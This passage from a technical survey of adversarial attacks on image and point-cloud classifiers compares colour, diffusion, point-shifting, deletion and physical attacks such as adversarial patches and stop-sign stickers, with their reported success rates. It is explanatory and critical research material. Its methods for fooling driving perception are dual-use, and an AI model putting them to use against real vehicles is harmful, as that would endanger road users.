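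The smoothness penalty also doesn't limit how far an image can move. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the penalty is zero for any flow that moves every pixel the same way. A low penalty doesn't guarantee a natural bend either. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the value of τ, flow attacks tended to shuffle pixels within small regions instead of deforming whole shapes.

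### Changing the colours

The simplest colour attack, SemanticAdv from 2018, shifts the hue and saturation of an image but leaves each pixel's brightness value unchanged, so outlines and shading remain. ReColorAdv searches for one function that maps old colours to new ones and applies it to every pixel. Because pixels with the same original colour all get the same new colour, the attack can't add speckled noise.

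ColorFool recolours a region freely only if a wide range of colours would look natural there, as with a wall but not a face or the sky. Natural Color Fool (NCF) extends this idea by taking realistic colours for each type of region from a large collection of labelled scenes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) combines colour changes with a flow field.

Other attacks keep a numerical budget but measure it with CIEDE2000, a formula designed to match how different two colours look to people. Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large, and the formula corrects for this. But attacks with a strict colour budget can transfer poorly to other models. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CIEDE2000 attack reduced its ResNet-50 surrogate's accuracy to 6.5%, but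 ten other classifiers still averaged 86.8%. NCF, which makes much more visible changes, reduced that average to 57.8%.

Changing an object's colour can also change the image's meaning. A blue car recoloured red is still a car, but changing a traffic light from red to green changes the right answer. No colour formula can distinguish these cases, because it has no information about the object.

### Counting how far brightness moves

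A Wasserstein budget treats brightness as a pile of material and charges for moving it. If πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between them, the cost of turning x into x′ is

W(x, x′) = min Σ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ,

where the minimum is over all ways of moving the material that start with x and end with x′. Both images need the same total brightness, so studies usually rescale it to 1.

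Suppose an image is black except for one white pixel. Moving that pixel one place or ten gives the same L2 distance, √2, but the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 10. Shifting the whole gravel photograph by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of at most about 1, however rough its texture. The Wasserstein distance suits small movements better than a pixel norm does, but it handles lighting poorly, because brightening a whole image adds intensity instead of moving it. A change with a small Wasserstein distance can also alter the correct label. For example, a few bright pixels are enough to close the gap in a handwritten "c" and make it an "o".

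### Editing and generating images

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent, into an image. Small changes to the latent tend to alter the pose, texture or background, while the picture stays plausible. An attacker can therefore search over latents instead of pixels. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) writes this as

maximise L(F(G(z + Δ)), y) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε,

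with G for the generator and z for the latent of the original image. (The symbols here match the earlier formulas.) The budget is still a norm, but it limits the change to the latent and leaves the pixels free.

In 2018, Song and colleagues generated adversarial images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The attacker chooses a class for the generator to produce, then searches for a latent vector (part of the generator's input) whose image the target classifier assigns to a different class. Because there is no original image to measure distance from, the intended label is correct only if the generator produced the chosen class. The search doesn't always need gradients. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN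 with Limited Queries* (2022) runs HopSkipJump on latent vectors, using only the classifier's decisions.

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, credits Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack as the first. DiffAttack runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards to find a slightly noisy latent from which Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, can rebuild the photograph. It then adjusts this latent for 30 rounds to minimise

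αL_attack + βL_transfer + γL_structure,

with weights of 10, 10,000 and 100.

- L_attack is minus the surrogate classifier's cross-entropy loss on the rebuilt image, so lowering it makes the surrogate more wrong.
- L_transfer uses the generator's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image relates to the object's name. The term is the variance of the average map. Lowering it spreads the attention evenly, so the generator no longer links the word "dog" to the dog. Chen and colleagues treat the generator as an extra surrogate here.
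- L_structure is the squared difference between the self-attention maps of the altered and original images. These maps record which parts of an image resemble each other, so this term preserves the layout.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 39.2%, compared with 40.9% for the best of five pixel attacks. DiffAttack was the most transferable attack for four of the six surrogates in the main comparison. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, however, it reduced accuracy only to 65.4%, while one pixel attack reduced it to 58.4%. The L_transfer term lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points in a test on Inception v3. Chen and colleagues report that targeted attacks transferred poorly.

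Later attacks differ mainly in what they hold fixed. ACA, a content-based attack from 2023, may change almost anything that the generator can redraw. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) brings back a soft limit on pixel changes. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) requires the original subject to remain the main content, and starts from images that contain a separate object, the "carrier", that the attack uses. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) returns to generating images from scratch, and steers the generator partly towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, such as "banana and burger".

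### How the results look to people

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether people notice such changes. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
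|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two average ratings differed by no more than 0.2, and no attack came close to meeting that threshold. But the participants were looking for signs of editing, and people who glance at a picture for another reason would probably notice less. An attack may also have to change an image more to fool a robust model than an ordinary one.

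These ratings also don't show whether the meaning survived. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires people to give the altered image the same label as the original, but they asked participants only about modification. A lizard that has obviously been recoloured is still recognisable as a lizard, but whether ACA's images keep their meaning is more doubtful. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. *SCA* (2024) reports a structural similarity of 0.51 for ACA, on a measure where identical images score 1.

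Many researchers rely on automatic scores instead of human ratings. Chen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the altered images with those from real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a similar distance with a newer network. By that measure, NCF was by far the most realistic of the six attacks, although people rated it the least convincing. Even the best automatic measure they found, which compares each altered image with its original, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

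The main weakness of every replacement for the pixel norm is that it only approximates human judgement. Smoothness penalties, colour formulas, latent distances and realism scores can all be wrong. An attack makes this worse because it searches for images that score well while fooling the classifier, and may find the ones on which the score is wrong. A better measure would reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues' proof implies that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

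### How far robustness to small changes carries over

Training against small L-infinity changes does little to protect a model from rotations and shifts. In Engstrom and colleagues' full grid search, this training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy on digits from 26.0% to 1.2%. Shifts caused the loss on digits. Under shifts alone, the standard model was 89.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 34.1%, while under rotations alone the two were almost equal. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

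Some of the protection from PGD training seems to carry over to warping, but the test may overstate it. Xiao and colleagues' warping attack succeeded on 98.8% of images against an undefended wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and on 31.6% against one trained with PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack, limited to 8/255, succeeded on 13.9% against the PGD-trained network. Xiao and colleagues call the test white-box, yet 13.9% is close to the error rate that Mądry and colleagues measured with images made on an undefended copy of their network. Direct attacks on their defended network caused errors on more than half of the images. If Xiao and colleagues also made their images on undefended networks, an attacker with the defended network's weights could probably do better than 31.6%.

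The success of colour and diffusion attacks depends on the method. Collins and colleagues measured success rates of 92.5% for DiffAttack and 74.8% for NCF against an ordinary ResNet-50. Fazlija and colleagues tested a robust ResNet-50 and found rates of 45.2% for DiffAttack and 92.2% for NCF. The two studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adversarial training may hinder subtle edits and still fail against strong recolouring.

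Collins and colleagues also tested transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to two versions of Inception, one of them adversarially trained.

| Images | Errors by ordinary Inception v3 | Errors by adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| DiffAttack | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| ACA | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 68.3% | 66.8% |

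Adversarial training made almost no difference to the generative attacks. The NatADiff figures are harder to interpret than the others because the unaltered baseline images are real photographs, and a classifier may make more errors on generated pictures even without an attack. Collins and colleagues say that distorted images inflated the success rate in one of their targeted tests. NatADiff also deliberately adds features of the wrong class, so if a picture meant to show a burger also contains something like a banana, "banana" may be a reasonable answer.

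## Attacks on point-cloud classifiers

Unlike an image, a point cloud has no fixed grid, so an attacker can move points in any direction, delete them or add new ones. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, name three obstacles to reusing image attacks. First, a cloud has no pixel values to adjust slightly. Second, new points can go anywhere, which makes the search space very large. Third, an Lp norm compares two lists value by value, so it can't compare clouds with different numbers of points.

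Because the points in a cloud have no fixed order, a norm can misstate the difference between two clouds even when they have the same number of points. If two points at opposite ends of an object swap places in the list, the shape stays the same, but the norm is as large as if both points had moved across the whole object.

Sampling also makes attacks harder, because the 1,024 points that a classifier receives may be a random selection from a larger scan. If an attacker moves 34 points in a scan of 10,240, an average of three or four will reach the classifier. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by altering the 1,024 points after sampling.

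### Measuring the distance between two clouds

Researchers usually match each point in the altered cloud S′ to the nearest point in the original cloud S. The one-sided Chamfer distance is the average of the squared gaps, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest gap:

D_C(S, S′) = (1/|S′|) Σ_{y∈S′} min_{x∈S} ‖x − y‖₂²

D_H(S, S′) = max_{y∈S′} min_{x∈S} ‖x − y‖₂

Xiang and colleagues also square the Hausdorff distance, so their values look much smaller. The table compares two changes to a cloud of 1,024 points.

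| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Hausdorff, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 0.5 | 0.000244 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Every point moves by 0.0156 | 0.000244 | 0.0156 | 0.000244 |

These values assume that each moved point is still closer to its starting position than to any other original point. The Chamfer distances are equal because 0.5²/1,024 and 0.0156² are both 0.000244. The first change leaves one point far from the surface, where a filter can remove it as an outlier, while the second leaves no outliers. A shift of 0.0156 is small compared with the gaps between points, which are about 0.11 when 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.

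The one-sided distances do not measure deletion. If an attacker removes half the points, every remaining point coincides with an original one, so both distances are zero. Two-sided versions fix this by also measuring the distance from each original point to the nearest point in the altered cloud. Xiang and colleagues leave out the second direction because adding points does not change the original ones.

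### Shifting and adding points

Xiang and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's image attack. Their attack minimises

f(x′) + λD(x, x′),

where f is Carlini and Wagner's logit gap and D is the size of the change. When the attack only shifts points, D can be the ordinary L2 norm, because each point keeps its place in the list.

One targeted attack on PointNet used 250 test objects from the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make the classifier label each object as each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attempts succeeded. The attack had no fixed perturbation budget and adjusted λ, the weight on perturbation size, to find the smallest change that succeeded. The average L2 size was 0.30. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that would shift each point by about 0.0095, less than 1% of the radius of the sphere containing the object.

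To add points, the attack places new ones on top of PointNet's critical points, which determine the network's output, then moves the new points along the gradient and discards any that barely move. This attack also succeeded every time. It added an average of 88 points with the Hausdorff distance as D and 51 with the Chamfer distance, but the outliers were more obvious with Chamfer, as the example above would suggest.

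Xiang and colleagues do not explain how an attacker could place such scattered points around a real object. They also tested compact clusters, which start where the critical points of the target class are concentrated. The loss for this attack penalises the largest distance between two points in a cluster, to keep it compact, and the Chamfer distance to the object, to keep it nearby. Another version adds small model aeroplanes and penalises changes to their shape.

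| Added shapes | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 78.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Aeroplanes | 54.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

A single cluster also had to be large, averaging 0.54 across, more than a quarter of the sphere's width, compared with 0.18 when there were three clusters. Several of these results fall short of the success rate of over 99% claimed for all targeted attacks in the paper's abstract.

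### Removing points

Deleting points at random barely affects PointNet. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, looked for the points whose loss does the most damage. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. They approximated it by moving a point towards the centre of the cloud, where it provides little information about the shape. If r is a point's distance from the centre, its score is

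s = −r² ∂L/∂r.

A high score means that moving the point towards the centre would raise the loss. The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats. To check that moving points to the centre approximates deleting them, Zheng and colleagues did each to the same 100 points. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of cases.

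The attack was tested on PointNet and two later networks. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to small regions, and DGCNN links each point to its neighbours. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after 200 of the 1,024 points are removed.

| Classifier | Random points deleted | Highest-scoring points deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | about 88% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

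Deleting the critical points that supplied the most maxima in PointNet's max-pooling step reduced the model's accuracy only to 58.1%, probably because many features can depend on a point without supporting the correct label.

These figures may overstate the number of errors. Zheng and colleagues report that people also took some of the reduced clouds for other objects, but did not measure how often this happened. A lamp without its base, for example, may no longer look like a lamp, in which case a new label is not clearly wrong.

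*Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019) showed that critical points also make networks that use a 3D grid vulnerable to attacks that hide part of an object. In a later comparison in *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), Wicker and Kwiatkowska's method fooled PointNet on 21.7% of ModelNet40 objects by deleting about 50 points, and fooled three newer classifiers on 7.5% to 12.8%. However, the same comparison gives a success rate of 60.5% for deleting the 200 highest-scoring points and 57.8% for deleting the 200 lowest-scoring ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that deleting low-scoring points raised PointNet's accuracy, to as much as 91.4%. The comparison's re-run of Zheng and colleagues' method may therefore differ from the original in some important way.

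### Keeping the surface intact

Early attacks that shifted points usually left many outliers, as *PointACL* (2022) notes in its review of the field. Later attacks added loss terms to prevent this.

Tsai and colleagues' nearest-neighbour loss calculates the average distance from each altered point to its closest neighbours in the altered cloud, and penalises points for which this distance is unusually large. It would penalise the point that moved by 0.5 in the earlier example. But a group of points can move away together and stay close to one another, so the attack also needs a limit on the distance from the original cloud. Their method also rebuilds a surface from the altered points and samples new points from it, which favours changes that can survive resampling.

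GeoA3 combines the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances with a curvature term, which compares how sharply the surface bends around each point before and after the attack. Suppose two neighbouring points on a flat table top are 0.11 apart, and one moves up by 0.0156 while the other moves down by 0.0156. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both small, but the line between the points now tilts by about 16 degrees. Such changes across the whole table would make its smooth surface look rough.

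Shape-invariant attacks instead restrict the direction in which each point can move, keeping it within the plane tangent to the surface at that point. This changes the spacing of points on a flat surface without changing its shape, but moves points slightly off a curved surface.

| Term or rule | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | a large average shift | one distant point |
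| Hausdorff distance | any distant point | small bumps everywhere |
| Nearest-neighbour loss | isolated points | a group that moves together |
| Curvature term | roughness on smooth surfaces | sliding along the surface |
| Sliding only | points leaving a flat surface | uneven spacing |

In Tang, Hao and colleagues' comparison, PGD, GeoA3 and a shape-invariant attack each fooled PointNet on every ModelNet40 object. The Hausdorff distance was 0.108 for PGD, 0.023 for the shape-invariant attack and 0.005 for GeoA3, the only one designed to minimise it. The shape-invariant attack had the smallest Chamfer distance.

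Penalties that describe the surface itself, such as those on nearest-neighbour distance and curvature, do not limit rotation, because turning an object keeps every distance between its points and every curvature the same. The attacker chooses a rotation R to maximise L(F(PR), y), where P is the cloud, and has at most three angles to search. A limit on how far points move does restrict rotation, since a turn of 10 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.17. Chamfer distance can still stay small, because a round bottle turned about its own axis occupies almost the same space. A sensible limit depends on the application, since cars on a road can face any direction but are rarely upside down.

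### Attacking an unseen classifier

The first attacks on point clouds transferred poorly to other classifiers. Xiang and colleagues generated adversarial examples on one PointNet model and counted a transfer as successful if another classifier gave any wrong label.

| Target | Shifted points | Three added clusters |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet with different starting weights | 5.5% | 48.3% |
| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% |
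| DGCNN | 1.9% | 16.9% |

They suggest that special properties of 3D models explain the low rates. The attack may also be a cause. It searches for the smallest change that fools one particular network, so its examples barely cross that network's decision boundary.

Later attacks give some support to the second explanation. AdvPC passes the altered cloud through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Both the altered and rebuilt clouds have to fool the surrogate, so the attack can't rely on details that the autoencoder removes. AOF, a frequency-based attack, connects neighbouring points and separates the shape into patterns that vary slowly or quickly across the surface. It concentrates on the slow ones, which describe the broad shape that different classifiers are likely to use.

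Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, re-ran these attacks on ModelNet40 with a PointNet surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 0.18. Against DGCNN, Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack succeeded on 1.4% of objects, the nearest-neighbour attack on 6.0%, AdvPC on 22.4% and AOF on 29.4%. The more transferable attacks also changed the clouds more, with AOF's Chamfer distance about 40 times that of the original attack.

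3DHacker adapts the label-only Boundary Attack. For images, such an attack can create a starting point by averaging two pictures pixel by pixel. Averaging coordinates makes little sense for point clouds, because the tenth point of a chair doesn't correspond to any particular point of a lamp. According to Li and colleagues, 3DHacker instead blends two clouds by their frequency patterns.

### Cages, small groups of points and shared shapes

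Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 extend these ideas in different directions. CageAttack, from Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, bends the whole object smoothly. It encloses the object in a mesh, the cage, and writes each point as a weighted average of the cage's corners:

pᵢ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼcⱼ, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λᵢⱼ = 1.

The attack then moves the corners instead of moving the points directly. If a corner has a weight of 0.6 for a point, moving the corner by 0.1 moves the point by 0.06. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together, which prevents isolated outliers without a separate penalty.

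Ten people compared the results of five attacks on 100 objects. They chose CageAttack's as the most plausible 64.0% of the time and the next best attack's 20.7% of the time. They were choosing between altered objects, so the result doesn't show that they would have given each one its original label.

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 15 of 1,024 points fooled PointNet. SCP, a later attack from Tang, Hao and colleagues, moves only a few points and searches for ones whose movements reinforce each other. It starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and builds a smaller group from them. It tests each candidate using the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the effect of moving one point changes when another moves. It adds the candidate only if the loss remains convex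 (curving upwards in every direction) or very nearly so.

The mathematical argument for this rule has a gap. A convex function's value at the average of several inputs is no higher than the average of its values at those inputs, but the paper's definition of cooperation requires the opposite. Convexity may still be useful, because the attack works by lowering this loss, but it does not prove that moving the points together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

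Tang, Hao and colleagues nevertheless report 100% success against four classifiers on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a collection of real indoor scans, while moving an average of 32 to 62 points. Moving two points fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 objects. They say SCP moves a hundredth as many points as dense attacks, but their table shows it moves roughly a sixteenth to a thirty-second as many. They also tuned SCP for maximum success but left the older sparse attacks at their published settings, which makes the comparison with Kim and colleagues' attack uneven. That attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of objects with 36 points.

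CoSA, from Tang, Liu and colleagues, is designed to fool classifiers other than the one used to build the attack. An autoencoder compresses each cloud into 384 numbers, and the attack describes the object as a mixture of five typical shapes from its class. It then changes those shapes along only three shared directions and rebuilds the cloud. These changes are meant to affect structure that many classifiers rely on. Attacks built on PointNet fooled DGCNN on 55.1% of ModelNet40 objects with a perturbation budget of 0.18. Removing the typical shapes lowered the rate to 32.2%, while removing the shared directions lowered it only to 52.3%.

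| | CageAttack | SCP | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change | no fixed budget | no fixed budget | L-infinity, 0.18 or 0.45 |
| Classifiers attacked | six | four | four |
| Success with full access, ModelNet40 | 100% | 100% | 96–98% at 0.18 |
| PointNet to DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 68.6% | not tested | 55.1% at 0.18 |
| PointNet to DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 68.4% | not tested | 66.2% at 0.18 |

CoSA allows large perturbations. If an object fills a sphere of radius 1, a limit of 0.18 on each coordinate lets a point move by up to 0.31. Raising the limit to 0.45 increased transfer to DGCNN only to 58.1%, which suggests that other parts of the loss were already limiting the perturbations.

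The transfer rates in the table do not show which attack is better, because differences in setup can change a rate about tenfold. For the shifting attack from PointNet to DGCNN, Xiang and colleagues measured 1.9% and the CoSA paper reports 1.4%, but the CageAttack paper reports 16.9%. Transfer also varies between targets. CageAttack's examples from PointNet fooled the PointMLP classifier 20.5% of the time, while those from an older deformation attack, Mani-ADV, fooled it 59.2% of the time. Keke Tang is the lead author of the CoSA, CageAttack and Mani-ADV papers, and each relies on its own re-runs of competing attacks, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

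### What the two datasets can show about a road

Researchers can use the thousands of labelled objects in ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN to find weaknesses in how a network recognises shapes, compare attacks, and see which points a classifier depends on. But both datasets contain separate objects, and a classifier only has to name each one.

Classifiers are also fragile without an attack, but tests on the clean shapes in ModelNet40 don't show how fragile. In *ModelNet40-E*, Alonso, Li and Li (2025) took classifiers trained only on clean objects and added simulated lidar errors to the test objects. The errors are larger at greater distances and on slanted surfaces, and a few points land in random places.

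| Classifier | Clean | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.9% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| PointNet++ | 91.6% | 70.9% | 52.8% | 16.2% |
| DGCNN | 88.8% | 60.1% | 50.5% | 37.0% |
| SimpleView | 85.6% | 84.6% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

In the middle of the light setting, the random error on a surface facing the sensor is about 0.5% of the object's width, which is close to the average shift in Xiang and colleagues' attack relative to object size. Real noise might therefore disrupt a carefully calculated change, or it might leave an object so close to a decision boundary that an even smaller change is enough to cause a misclassification. Alonso and colleagues didn't test attacks, so their results can't settle which effect is stronger. SimpleView had the lowest accuracy on clean objects and the highest at every level of noise, so a ranking on clean ModelNet40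 can also be misleading.

ScanObjectNN is more realistic than ModelNet40 because its scans include noise, hidden surfaces and background clutter. Attack results can differ greatly between the two datasets: in Tang, Liu and colleagues' tests, the nearest-neighbour attack transferred from PointNet to DGCNN on 6.0% of ModelNet40 objects but 49.3% of ScanObjectNN objects, with the same budget. However, ScanObjectNN's indoor scans don't reproduce the distances or the sparse, one-sided views of a lidar on a car. A car that returns 1,024 points at 10 metres returns about 64 at 40 metres, so moving 34 points would alter 3% of the cloud at 10 metres and more than half of it at 40 metres.

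Neither dataset tests detection or tracking. Most of the attacks also edit coordinates freely, whereas a real lidar records points only along its beams. An attacker on the road may therefore be unable to reproduce a point cloud that fools a classifier in the laboratory, although researchers have fooled PointNet with a few 3D-printed objects.

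## Physical attacks on camera-based driving

Someone attacking a car from outside can't edit the pixel values that reach its model. They can only change an object or the light in the scene and leave the camera to take the picture. A perturbation is physically realisable if the attacker can produce it in this way and it still causes the error in the camera's image. It has to survive changes in:

- distance, which determines how many pixels the object covers;
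- viewing angle, which distorts the object's shape;
- light, which alters its brightness and colours;
- printing, because printers can't produce every colour and don't reproduce the others exactly;
- the camera, which adds blur and noise.

Distance alone makes many of the perturbations described so far ineffective. A typical American stop sign is about 76 cm high. If it is 20 pixels high in the image, each pixel averages the colour over almost 4 cm of the sign, so a pattern of 1 cm light and dark stripes appears as plain grey.

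### Expectation over transformation

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when they photographed it almost head-on. Such images often stopped working from other viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of viewpoint in the attack itself. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that

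maximises log P(t | x′) subject to d(x′, x) < ε,

where P(t | x′) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label t. But the model on the other side of a camera receives T(x′), where T is a transformation that the attacker can't predict, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages over transformations drawn at random from a chosen range:

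maximise E_T[log P(t | T(x′))] subject to E_T[d(T(x′), T(x))] < ε.

The distance limit also applies after the transformation, because the aim is to limit how different the object looks in the camera's image. Athalye and colleagues replace this limit with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did, and

maximise E_T[log P(t | T(x′)) − λ d(T(x′), T(x))].

The attack can't calculate the average over every possible view, so at each step it samples a few dozen new transformations, averages their gradients and changes x′ slightly. For a flat image, each transformation has the form T(x) = Ax + b, where A moves and mixes pixels and b changes the brightness or adds noise. The gradient for the printed pattern is then Aᵀ times the gradient for the camera's image, because Aᵀ maps each camera pixel back to the parts of the pattern it came from. The same formula works for a solid object if x is the pattern on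 its surface and a 3D renderer supplies A and b for each pose.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. The table shows how often the classifier gave each kind of label across many views.

| Test | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 patterned 3D objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
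| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The target label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. But the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3 units, whereas a sign's apparent width grows fourfold as a car approaches from 40 metres to 10. EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work outside the range of views the attacker chose.

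An attack that must work from more views generally needs a larger perturbation. Suppose an attacker needs to raise a linear classifier's score by 2 and can change two input values. From the front, the weights on these values are 3 and 4, and the smallest sufficient change is (0.24, 0.32), with a length of 0.4. From the side, the weights are 3 and −4, so the same change lowers the score by 0.56. The smallest change that works from both views is (0.67, 0), with a length of 0.67. Each added view either increases the length of the smallest sufficient change or leaves it the same.

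Attackers also tend to use coarse, high-contrast patterns because these survive blur and distance, but people notice them more easily. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, the average colour change per pixel was about 100 times larger for 3D objects that could face any direction than for flat images that turned by at most 22.5 degrees.

### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. Their attack replaces one region of the image with a pattern that can have any colours. If A(p, x, l, T) is image x with the patch p pasted at location l after transformation T, the attack looks for the patch that

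maximises E_{x,T,l}[log P(t | A(p, x, l, T))].

Averaging over images as well as transformations makes the patch work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches at random places in 400 test images for each patch size, and these worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. A patch made on four classifiers and tested on a fifth had to cover more of the image than one made with full access to the classifier being attacked. A patch tested on another company's phone app had some effect, but only if it took up a large part of the picture.

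These classifiers give one label to a whole scene, so the patch only needs to be more prominent than everything else. A detector labels each object separately. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report the patch as a toaster and still find the other objects. If they are right, a patch on a wall beside a stop sign would not hide the sign.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered the sign itself. Their method, RP2, looks for the perturbation δ that

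minimises λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[L(F(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)].

M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, so the attack can't change the background. NPS, the non-printability score, compares each colour in the pattern with the colours a printer can produce, and is zero if they all match. The last term is the average loss for the target label over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, where Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to fit each picture. Some of these pictures were real photographs taken at different distances and angles, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

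The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one on 17 types of American sign and one on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. The target label was a speed limit, and the table gives the share of images that received it.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
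| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not given |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure in the fixed-camera column comes from tests at 15 combinations of distance and angle, with the camera 1.5 to 12 metres from the sign. For the moving tests, the researchers filmed with a phone while driving towards the sign at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. The wrong label often had a modest probability. It ranged from 37% to 79% in the fixed-camera test of the black and white stickers on the American classifier.

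Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, which a car would have to do automatically. With less exact, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They did not test a detector or a production vehicle's own software.

### The dispute over detectors in 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks posed little danger to a moving car. They reasoned that a perturbation works only from a narrow range of distances and angles. A car approaching a sign takes many pictures, so it would classify the sign correctly in most of them, and a majority vote over recent frames would outweigh the errors.

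Researchers used three standard attacks to alter pictures of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often the YOLO detector found the sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient-sign step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

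At half a metre, two of the attacks roughly halved detection. At 1.5 metres, none had a clear effect, although the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. In a road test, Lu and colleagues attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it once reported a sports ball for two frames, which the researchers attributed to low resolution and ordinary error.

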